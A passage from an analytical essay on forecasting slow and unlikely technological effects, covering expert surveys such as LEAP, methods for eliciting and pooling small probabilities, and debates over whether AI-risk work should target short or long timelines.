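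The tournament also can't identify whom to trust about the distant future. The researchers hoped that people who were accurate on short-term questions would share a view of long-run risks, but accuracy had almost no correlation with those views. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback on accuracy is slow and no short-term outcome is a good stand-in for the long-term one. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, but even those results will provide little evidence about effects that take 40 years.

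### Solar power, fusion and the choice of examples

Solar power is the strongest case of a slow-spreading technology that experts underestimated. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over the decade, and none exceeded 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade.

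Solar cells had existed since the 1950s, so forecasters had enough data. The cost of solar had fallen by a fairly steady fraction with every doubling of total production. Many of the models overrode that trend with a minimum cost or a limit on how fast solar could grow. Simply extending the trend would have produced much better forecasts.

Forecasters also make the opposite error of expecting a technology too soon, and fusion power is the standard example. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was selling electricity. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described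 molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. Many enthusiasts expected them within a few decades, but no laboratory has built a general-purpose one.

Neither list shows which way forecasters usually err, because people chose the examples after seeing how they turned out. Suppose forecasters give each of 200 technologies a 10 percent chance of mattering within 30 years, and they are exactly right. About 20 will succeed and 180 will fail. Someone could then fill a book with true stories about the 20 breakthroughs that experts dismissed, or about the 180 disappointments, even though the forecasts were unbiased. To detect a bias, someone would have to count both the successes and the failures. If 35 of the 200 had succeeded, for example, 10 percent would probably have been too low.

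In a list of forecasting errors, the choice of forecasters matters as much as the choice of technologies. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the New York Times in 1903 put powered flight one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. It adds that forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. All its examples are of people who expected progress too late, but in 1903 some inventors also believed they were about to fly and crashed. For almost any technology, a list could quote some people who were too optimistic and others who were too pessimistic.

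Even a fair list of overestimated technologies would mix two mistakes, expecting a technology too soon and overestimating the chance that it works at all. Musk was wrong about when robotaxis would arrive in large numbers, but they may still be as important as he expected. Molecular assemblers may never work. A forecaster who counts both as "overestimated" can't tell whether to lengthen the delay or lower the probability.

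Forecasters may tend to underestimate technologies with a long record of falling costs and overestimate those without one. Solar power had such a record, and model projections for it were too low. Fusion, molecular assemblers and large-scale carbon capture had none, and people expected too much of them. This pattern would make sense, since a trend is good evidence and people without one tend to rely on hope, but it is a guess from a handful of famous cases. If it holds, the usual error with brain emulation and genetic enhancement, which also lack such a record, would be to expect too much of them.

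The evidence does not show that forecasters generally give these effects too low a probability. They probably do for effects nobody has thought to list and for outcomes at the far ends of a range, but they more often overestimate the probability of named, striking and unlikely events. For slow technologies, forecasters have made large errors in both directions, and nobody has compiled the unselected list of cases that would show which is more common.

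### What gets lost in the summary

There is much better evidence that summarising forecasts in a headline figure hides these effects. In the survey Hadshar describes, superforecasters estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an economic change just as profound. About 26 percent of them thought AGI by then was at least as likely as not, though their median of 13 percent makes the group sound mostly dismissive.

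The mean must have been higher than the median of 13 percent. If 26 percent of the group answered 50 percent or more, their answers add at least 13 points to the mean. Another 24 percent answered at or above the median, which adds at least 3 more. The mean was therefore at least 16 percent, even if everyone in the bottom half answered zero, and it was probably well above that.

The same thing happens within a single person's forecast, where an unlikely chip breakthrough or economic boom barely moves the median. People can also obscure late effects by quoting the result of a ten-year forecast without stating the time span.

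The median is still a good choice for a single best guess. In the tournament, the median of everyone's answers was more accurate than the typical individual's answers by roughly one standard deviation. But it isn't enough for a planner who needs to know about the other outcomes.

Summaries can also exaggerate. The news reports that treated *AI 2027* as a firm prediction made its date sound near certain. The studies of causes of death found that newspapers in the 1970s gave dramatic events far more space than their frequency justified. A striking scenario with a 5 percent chance might get too little weight in an official forecast's median and too much in the article about it. A slow effect is more likely to get too little weight in both, because it doesn't change the headline number or make a good story.

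The claim that summaries of forecasts leave out slow and unlikely effects is therefore the best supported of the three, at least for official and statistical summaries. Readers can check it using only the forecaster's own distribution. This claim also puts the least blame on forecasters, because many publish the full distribution and other people quote only the middle of it.

### Whether people act on small probabilities

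Even if a forecast states a small probability clearly, its readers may give it too much or too little weight. Psychologists have studied this with simple gambles and found that how people weigh small probabilities depends on how they learn the odds.

People tend to overreact to small probabilities when they are told the odds. In experiments reported in *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), 72 people chose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 5. The two options have the same expected value, but 72 percent took the gamble. When the choice was between a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 5, 83 percent took the certain loss. Kahneman and Tversky explained both results by proposing that each outcome has a decision weight, which measures its influence on the choice, and that this weight exceeds the probability when the outcome is very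 unlikely. This could help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

The effect reverses when people learn the odds by trying things out. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a set of gambles for real money. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half could press two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice that counted.

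In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of 32 points. Of those who read the description, 48 percent took the gamble, compared with 20 percent of those who pressed the buttons. In another, the choice was between a 2.5 percent chance of 32 points and a 25 percent chance of 3 points, and 64 percent of the first group chose the chance of 32 points, compared with 12 percent of the second. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

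Much of the explanation is that many students never saw the rare result, because they pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006), Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed the data. They point out that if 100 people each play eight rounds of a gamble with a 2.5 percent chance of a nonzero result, about 82 will see only zeros. When they replaced the true odds with the odds each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory again. On this account, the students had no way of knowing about the risk they seemed to ignore.

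Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that sampling error could not fully explain the underweighting. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), partly supports both sides. It combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 points, much less than in the first experiment, but reached about 20 points when one option was a sure thing. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained after the researchers almost eliminated sampling error.

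Technological surprises are rare enough for small samples to matter a great deal. If some kind of breakthrough has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, an official has a 55 percent chance of going through a 30-year career without seeing one. An official who relies on that experience will probably plan as if none will happen, while one who reads "2 percent a year" in a report may give it more weight than it deserves. Most people who make decisions about AI have both kinds of information, and these experiments don't show which will influence them more.

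People have sometimes left known risks out of their plans. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate the chance of failure for a new dam. Sales of earthquake insurance rose sharply after a quake and then fell as memories faded, although the danger had hardly changed. People living on flood plains tended to treat the largest flood they remembered as the largest possible. In each case, people neglected the risk more because they had not seen the event recently than because its probability was small.

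Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for measures against global catastrophe is the closest thing to a test for AI itself. If they are right, a US government that declines to fund the measures is giving a known risk less weight than its own rules require. But an official may accept their probability of disaster and reject the measures because he or she doubts they would work. The complaint that funders neglect research on human enhancement has the same weakness, because a small budget is a sign of neglect only if a larger one would achieve something.

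## Methods for eliciting and reporting slow and unlikely effects

Some of these errors come from how people ask for forecasts and what they publish, so better methods could reduce them. Many examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

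*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of its first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts earn about $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the experts invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. Weighting the answers to match the invited group hardly changed the results.

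Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute specifies in advance how it will determine each outcome. Adoption has its own questions, so a panellist can predict very capable AI that spreads slowly. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. The institute also shows panellists past data, which can mislead. For this question it gave a starting figure of 2 percent, but a newer version of the underlying study puts the figure at around 4 percent.

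In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average probabilities.

| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below: technology of the decade or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
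| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who considered level 8, "technology of the century," the likeliest outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. But experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35 percent, the same as level 8. The scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for about 80 percent of the expected impact, which the mean level of 8.06 would not show.

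The 2040 deadline also makes low answers ambiguous. Someone ranking electricity in 1899, when few factories had switched to electric motors, might have put it well below level 8. A panellist who chooses level 7 for AI may think it will never matter much, or that it will matter a great deal by 2070. Asking about both 2040 and 2070 would distinguish the two views.

### Whether, when and under what conditions

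The institute often splits a forecast into two questions, asking whether something will happen at all and, if so, when. This suits effects that are both late and unlikely, because it separates the probability from the delay.

Reports can easily lose the distinction between whether an event will happen and when it will happen if it does. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall median is probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. A technology that would be ready in 2050 therefore has about a 60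 percent chance of arriving before AGI. Treating 2050 as the overall median would lower that chance to 50 percent and raise the implied constant hazard rate from about 2 percent a year to almost 3 percent.

A forecaster can also ask about an outcome separately for each branch. The total probability is each branch's probability multiplied by the probability of the outcome in that branch, added up over all the branches. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The economists surveyed in 2025–26 gave slow, moderate and rapid progress average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. If the risk under moderate progress were 2 percent, the total would be

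0.39 × 2 + 0.47 × 2 + 0.14 × 10 = 3.1 percent

and rapid progress would account for 45 percent of it. If moderate progress were as dangerous as rapid progress, the total would be 6.9 percent.

The method fails if the branches overlap or don't cover every possibility. The answers also don't show what causes the difference, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation. Officials usually want to know what their own choices would change, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute similarly combined four scenarios for 2030 with probability forecasts to find the actions most likely to lead to a good outcome.

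### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested using interviews to choose the branches. They asked 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would change their minds. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much they would revise their estimate of extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

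McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to revise their view after learning the answer. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting platforms. The highest-ranked question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34 percent of the maximum value, compared with 0.23 percent for a platform question about brain emulation.

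Unlikely events score low on this measure even when they would matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and would raise it to 5.5 percent after some event. If the event has a 10 percent chance, the average revision is 0.9 percentage points, counting the small downward revision if it doesn't happen. If the event has a 1 percent chance, the average revision is 0.09 points. This difference is a good reason to monitor the likelier event, but it doesn't justify leaving the less likely one out of a forecast.

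The interviewers also asked only for events with at least a 10 percent chance, but that could be the chance given an earlier event in the tree. If an event has a 10 percent chance given an earlier event that itself has a 10 percent chance, the chance of both is 1 percent. A tree can therefore reach unlikely developments in steps, if someone thinks of the first step.

The process was laborious, and eight forecasters is a small sample. All the participants were either worried experts or relatively sceptical superforecasters, so the study can't separate expertise from opinion. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* raises the more basic problem that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of conditions may fit one person's reasoning but not another's.

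### What quartiles leave out

For most quantities, LEAP panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. For the share of work hours in 2030, the median expert's figures were 9, 18 and 28 percent. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The middle half of the combined distribution runs from 7 to 35 percent. They calculate that 53 percent of its variance comes from individuals' own uncertainty and 47 percent from disagreement between them. Reporting only the median would leave out both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

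Three quartiles provide almost no information about an outcome with a 5 percent probability. An expert would give the same three answers whether an unlikely boom multiplied output by 5 or by 87, because both outcomes lie far above the 75th percentile. The fitted curve covers the lowest and highest quarters of the distribution, but its shape there depends on the formula the analyst chose. Murphy and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their results may be less reliable in the tails.

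To cover the unlikely case, it would also help to ask how likely output is to more than quintuple by 2045 and how large it would be if it did. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles is quicker, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

### Comparing small probabilities with known risks

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

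*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) proposes eliciting low probabilities by comparison. An interviewer names a familiar risk and asks whether the event being forecast is more or less likely. For brain emulation, the interviewer could use coin tosses. The chance of five heads in a row is 3 percent, of seven 0.8 percent, and of ten about 0.1 percent. A forecaster who thinks brain emulation is less likely than five heads but more likely than seven has given a usable range of 0.8 to 3 percent without having to invent a number.

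The experimental evidence that comparisons with other risks improve estimates of unlikely hazards is mixed. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of such hazards, some after seeing the likelihoods of other risks. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. But people still gave very different answers on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale, and the comparisons did not narrow that gap. They also did not make the ranking of hazards more consistent across scales.

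A forecaster should therefore ask in both formats and treat a large difference between the answers as a sign that the person has no stable estimate. A commenter on the institute's proposal also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. The same commenter suggested pointing out what people's answers imply. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction from all biological causes at 1 percent and from natural pandemics at 0.8 percent has attributed four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics, and may want to revise one of the figures.

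### Combining several people's answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that a technology works at 1, 3 and 30 percent. The median is 3 percent and the mean is 11.3 percent. A third way to combine the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The three forecasts have odds of 0.0101, 0.0309 and 0.4286. The product of these odds is 0.000134 and its cube root is 0.0512, which converts back to a probability of 0.0512/1.0512, or 4.9 percent.

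| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 30% | 3% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 3%, 60% | 3% | 21.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.001%, 3%, 30% | 3% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The choice of how to combine forecasts hardly matters for events near even odds, but it can change a small probability several times over. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are, which protects it against careless answers but also discards a well-informed minority. Murphy and colleagues note that the median performs well in many settings. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on the lowest, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero, so this method is risky when people guess carelessly at tiny numbers.

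The mean is right if one of the three forecasters is correct and nobody knows which, for the same reason that a forecaster unsure of the hazard rate should average survival probabilities. It also keeps the branches of a forecast adding up to 100 percent, which is why the institute uses averages when panellists divide their probability among scenarios. The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have studied similar evidence and whose odds are equally likely to be too high or too low. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, their geometric mean doubles too, whereas the mean probability can differ depending on whether forecasters update before or after combining their forecasts.

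Someone deciding whether to fund an unlikely technology would usually start with the mean forecast, since expected value depends on it, and then check whether one forecaster accounts for most of it. Publishing the individual forecasts lets readers do this.

### Scoring forecasts that won't resolve for decades

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and panellists get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the incentive to do so is weak for unlikely events. If the true chance is 5 percent, a panellist who reports 5 percent has an expected score of 0.0475, and reporting zero raises it by only 0.0025, to 0.05.

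Distant events may not be resolved within a panellist's lifetime, so one option is to score forecasts of nearer milestones instead. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of experts put it below 30 percent. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. These results suggest that many panellists expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they are weak evidence about how well the panel predicts effects that take decades.

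Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues recommended in 2022. It rewards skilled forecasters for predicting one another's judgements. If everyone expects the others to reason carefully, the best strategy is to reason carefully too. The method works worst for effects that most of the group has overlooked, because it penalises a correct minority. For example, a panellist who thinks brain emulation has a 5 percent chance, but expects the others to say 0.5 percent, scores better by writing 0.5 percent.

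Questions about other people's opinions can also confuse readers. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance might expect 90 percent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. Their best answer is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5 percent. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It is safer to ask for the probability directly as well, even though nobody can score it.

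### Giving adoption its own place

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, identifies three main disagreements behind AI forecasts: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI would improve afterwards, and how fast it would spread. But none of the forecasting methods it reviews (surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, extrapolated trends and market signals) models how a technology spreads through an economy. A survey can collect predicted deployment dates, but those dates don't show which contracts, regulations or old buildings cause the wait.

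The review recommends bringing in econometricians and historians of technology, because current forecasting relies on a narrow range of methods. It also proposes that governments name events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Both triggers track capability, so a government worried about slow effects would also need triggers based on adoption, such as the share of firms that let AI act without a person's approval.

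The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further in separating adoption from capability. It builds five futures from six uncertainties and scores adoption on its own axis, from 1 to 5. An earlier version had combined adoption with job losses. AI progress slows in two of the futures, but firms and people adopt AI widely in one and only to a limited extent in the other. Every future includes barriers to adoption, so even very capable AI spreads unevenly.

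The paper deliberately gives no probabilities. It argues that calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty and that officials should test policies against every scenario. Such tests help a department find a plan's weak points, but not decide how much to spend on fixing them. An official might also give a scenario with a 3 percent chance as much attention as one with a 40 percent chance. Adding probabilities would take more than one number per scenario, because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and one can turn into another.

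Unlikely combinations also drop out early. In 2023 the team began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed those it considered implausible or incoherent, and had experts choose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The 2026 version follows the same general method and stops at 2030, so it leaves out most late effects too.

### A worked record for one technology

A forecaster can record a slow and unlikely technology with four numbers. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of working and needs 25 years to mature, the hazard rate for transformative AI is 5 percent a year, and the technology would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points if it matured first. The expected reduction in risk is

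0.10 × 0.95^25 × 20 = 0.10 × 0.277 × 20 = 0.55 percentage points

The ranges in the table are illustrative, and each result changes one input while keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Result if halved | Result if doubled | Plausible range | Result across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working, 10% | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1% to 30% | 0.06 to 1.66 |
| Delay, 25 years | 1.05 | 0.15 | 15 to 35 years | 0.93 to 0.33 |
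| Hazard rate, 5% a year | 1.06 | 0.14 | 2% to 10% | 1.21 to 0.14 |
| Risk reduction, 20 points | 0.28 | 1.11 | 5 to 40 points | 0.14 to 1.11 |

Doubling the delay or the hazard reduces the result most, by nearly three-quarters. But forecasters are more unsure about some inputs than others. Varying the chance of working across its plausible range changes the result by a factor of 30, compared with about 8 for the hazard and the size of the risk reduction, and less than 3 for the delay. More research on whether the technology can work would therefore improve this estimate most. The result also depends on the pooling method. When the three forecasts of the chance of working, 1, 3 and 30 percent, are pooled, the result is 0.17 points using the median, 0.27 using the geometric mean of odds and 0.63 using the mean.

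If the inputs are independent, the record can hold a single average for the chance that the technology works and for the risk reduction, because the result is proportional to each. It needs a range for the hazard and the delay. If the hazard is equally likely to be 2 or 10 percent, the result rises to 0.68 points. If the delay is equally likely to be 15 or 35 years, the result rises to 0.63 points. Using only the average delay would miss the chance that the technology arrives early, when it is much more likely to be in time.

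A funder would want one more figure, the acceleration value. Having this technology five years sooner would add 0.16 points.

The 20-point reduction is the easiest entry to get wrong, because it applies only in futures where transformative AI takes more than 25 years to arrive. By then, researchers may have made AI safer by other means, leaving less risk to remove. If the technology would cut the risk by 20 points today but by only 8 points in those futures, the correct entry is 8, and the result falls to 0.22 points.

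## How much effort slow and unlikely effects deserve

Two funders can agree on every number in a record like that one and still be right to back different projects. A forecast gives the probability of each timeline. The value of an effort also depends on its leverage, which is how much it would change the outcome if a particular timeline were the true one:

V = Σ P(T) × L(T)

Here P(T) is the probability of timeline T, L(T) is the effort's leverage on it, and the sum runs over all the timelines.

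Suppose transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years. A quick project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 units if AI arrives in that time and by 1 unit if it arrives later. A slow project would lower the risk by nothing in the first case and by 2 units in the second. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 units, for the quick project and 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 units, for the slow one, so the slow project is better. A more experienced team might run the quick project well enough to lower the risk by 10 units if AI arrives within five years. The expected reduction would then be 2.8 units, which would make the quick project the better choice for that team under the same forecast.

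### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

In his Forethought essay, Ord uses writing a book as an example of a slow project. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and begin to influence people, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. The book therefore keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

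The discount grows with the time a project needs, though more slowly than people with a single date in mind might expect. If Ord's survival probability falls at a steady rate between his median and his 90th percentile, a project that needs 25 years keeps about 39 percent of its value. Ord accepts that a five-year project could lose as much as half its value. But Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord thinks this matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a quick one.

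Multiples that large usually come from growth. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord chose this example knowing how it turned out, and most new organisations never grow that much. If a project has a 1 in 10 chance of achieving 20 times as much as the quick alternative, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is twice that of the alternative before the discount and 1.6 times after it.

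Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. That increase is sometimes larger than the value slow work loses because it might finish too late.

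Ord thinks governments do far too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already specialise in AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. In the interview he compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks to divert the lava for the second. He would rather have people specialise than work on both, as long as somebody covers each plausible period.

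### The case for concentrating on short timelines

In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gives about a 25 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. At 50 percent, the quick project in the first example beats the slow one by 2 units to 1. But Ord's book would keep at least half its value, so much of the disagreement must be about leverage.

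Greenblatt gives several reasons why effort has more leverage on short timelines. Fewer people are preparing for them. Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so it is easier to design something that will fit the circumstances. He expects people to think better about near, concrete situations than about remote ones. He also considers short timelines more dangerous, and thinks most efforts achieve more where the danger is greater.

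That last reason holds only up to a point. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* mentions a model in which success follows a logistic curve. In that model, a small push changes the probability of success, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), so it has the most effect when the odds are even and very little when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. The table applies this to two invented forecasters who both give "early" arrival a probability of one fifth.

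| | Chance of success, early / late | Leverage, early / late | Share of an effort's value from early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% / 90% | 0.24 / 0.09 | 40% |
| Pessimist | 1% / 20% | 0.01 / 0.16 | 2% |

Half of the optimist's catastrophes happen in the fifth of cases where AGI arrives early, so the optimist should give early arrival twice the attention its probability suggests, while the pessimist should nearly ignore early arrival. Benson-Tilsen reasons like the pessimist when he writes that little could save us if AGI were five years away, unless making it safe turned out to be easy. Greenblatt acknowledges that his conclusion depends on his views on risk.

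Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if AI comes early. Delaney adds that people can switch from short-term to long-term plans as evidence comes in, but can't easily do the reverse. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. Greenblatt seems to agree, since he argued in a separate post that funders were putting too little into longtermist community building.

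One commenter on Ord's Forethought essay, replying to Greenblatt, doubts that focusing on short timelines does so little harm if AI comes late. The commenter argues that Anthropic and others have used the possibility of early AI to justify moving to the frontier, and have then pushed it forward. This is a serious objection to founding or funding an AI company for the sake of safety, but it has little bearing on writing emergency plans or testing models for dangerous behaviour.

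Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution. That is about 2033 on Ord's figures, and it leaves time for a five-year project but not for a generation of enhanced children.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed attempt to compare leverage across timelines is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and MacAskill. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

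If automation happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably achieve it, in a world much like the present one. If it happens by 2035, AI will have had a decade to spread, and China may be in the lead. If it happens by 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower, giving institutions more time to react.

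Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, so preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes the world. The second is to improve a future without a takeover, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

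Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the future's expected value lies in outcomes close to the best possible. They estimate how good the future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate, then MacAskill's.

| Chance, given no AI takeover and success in the rows above | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
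| No other lasting catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth about 30 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and about 50 percent more by MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Taylor and MacAskill also value the future 55 to 90 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. The upper figure is Taylor's and looks like an arithmetic slip, because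 her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14. Correcting this lowers her figure from about 90 percent to 75.

They conclude that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plan for the early end of that range, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes soon. Funders should plan for the later end, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The community concerned with these risks has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that pace it would be two to six times larger in eight years. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour planning for timelines of more than 10 years. They expect a takeover to be less likely then, but are unsure whether improvements would be easier or harder to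 make.

Taylor and MacAskill call this a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. Short timelines could easily have come first with a slightly different model, or if the same estimates had been made on another day. They think the most important point is that people should account for the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

The figures justify that caution. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor describes her estimates in both rows as guesses she can't fully explain, and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about the second. The row on extreme concentration of power contributes only 5 to 8 percent, although Taylor and MacAskill name such concentration as the main drawback of short timelines. (Less extreme concentration also lowers the row on values.)

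The note also leaves out the probability of each date, and those probabilities have changed since January. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so it considers the short scenario more likely than it did before. But only about a year of that scenario remains, so work that hasn't started yet can do little to affect it.

### When every funder makes the same choice

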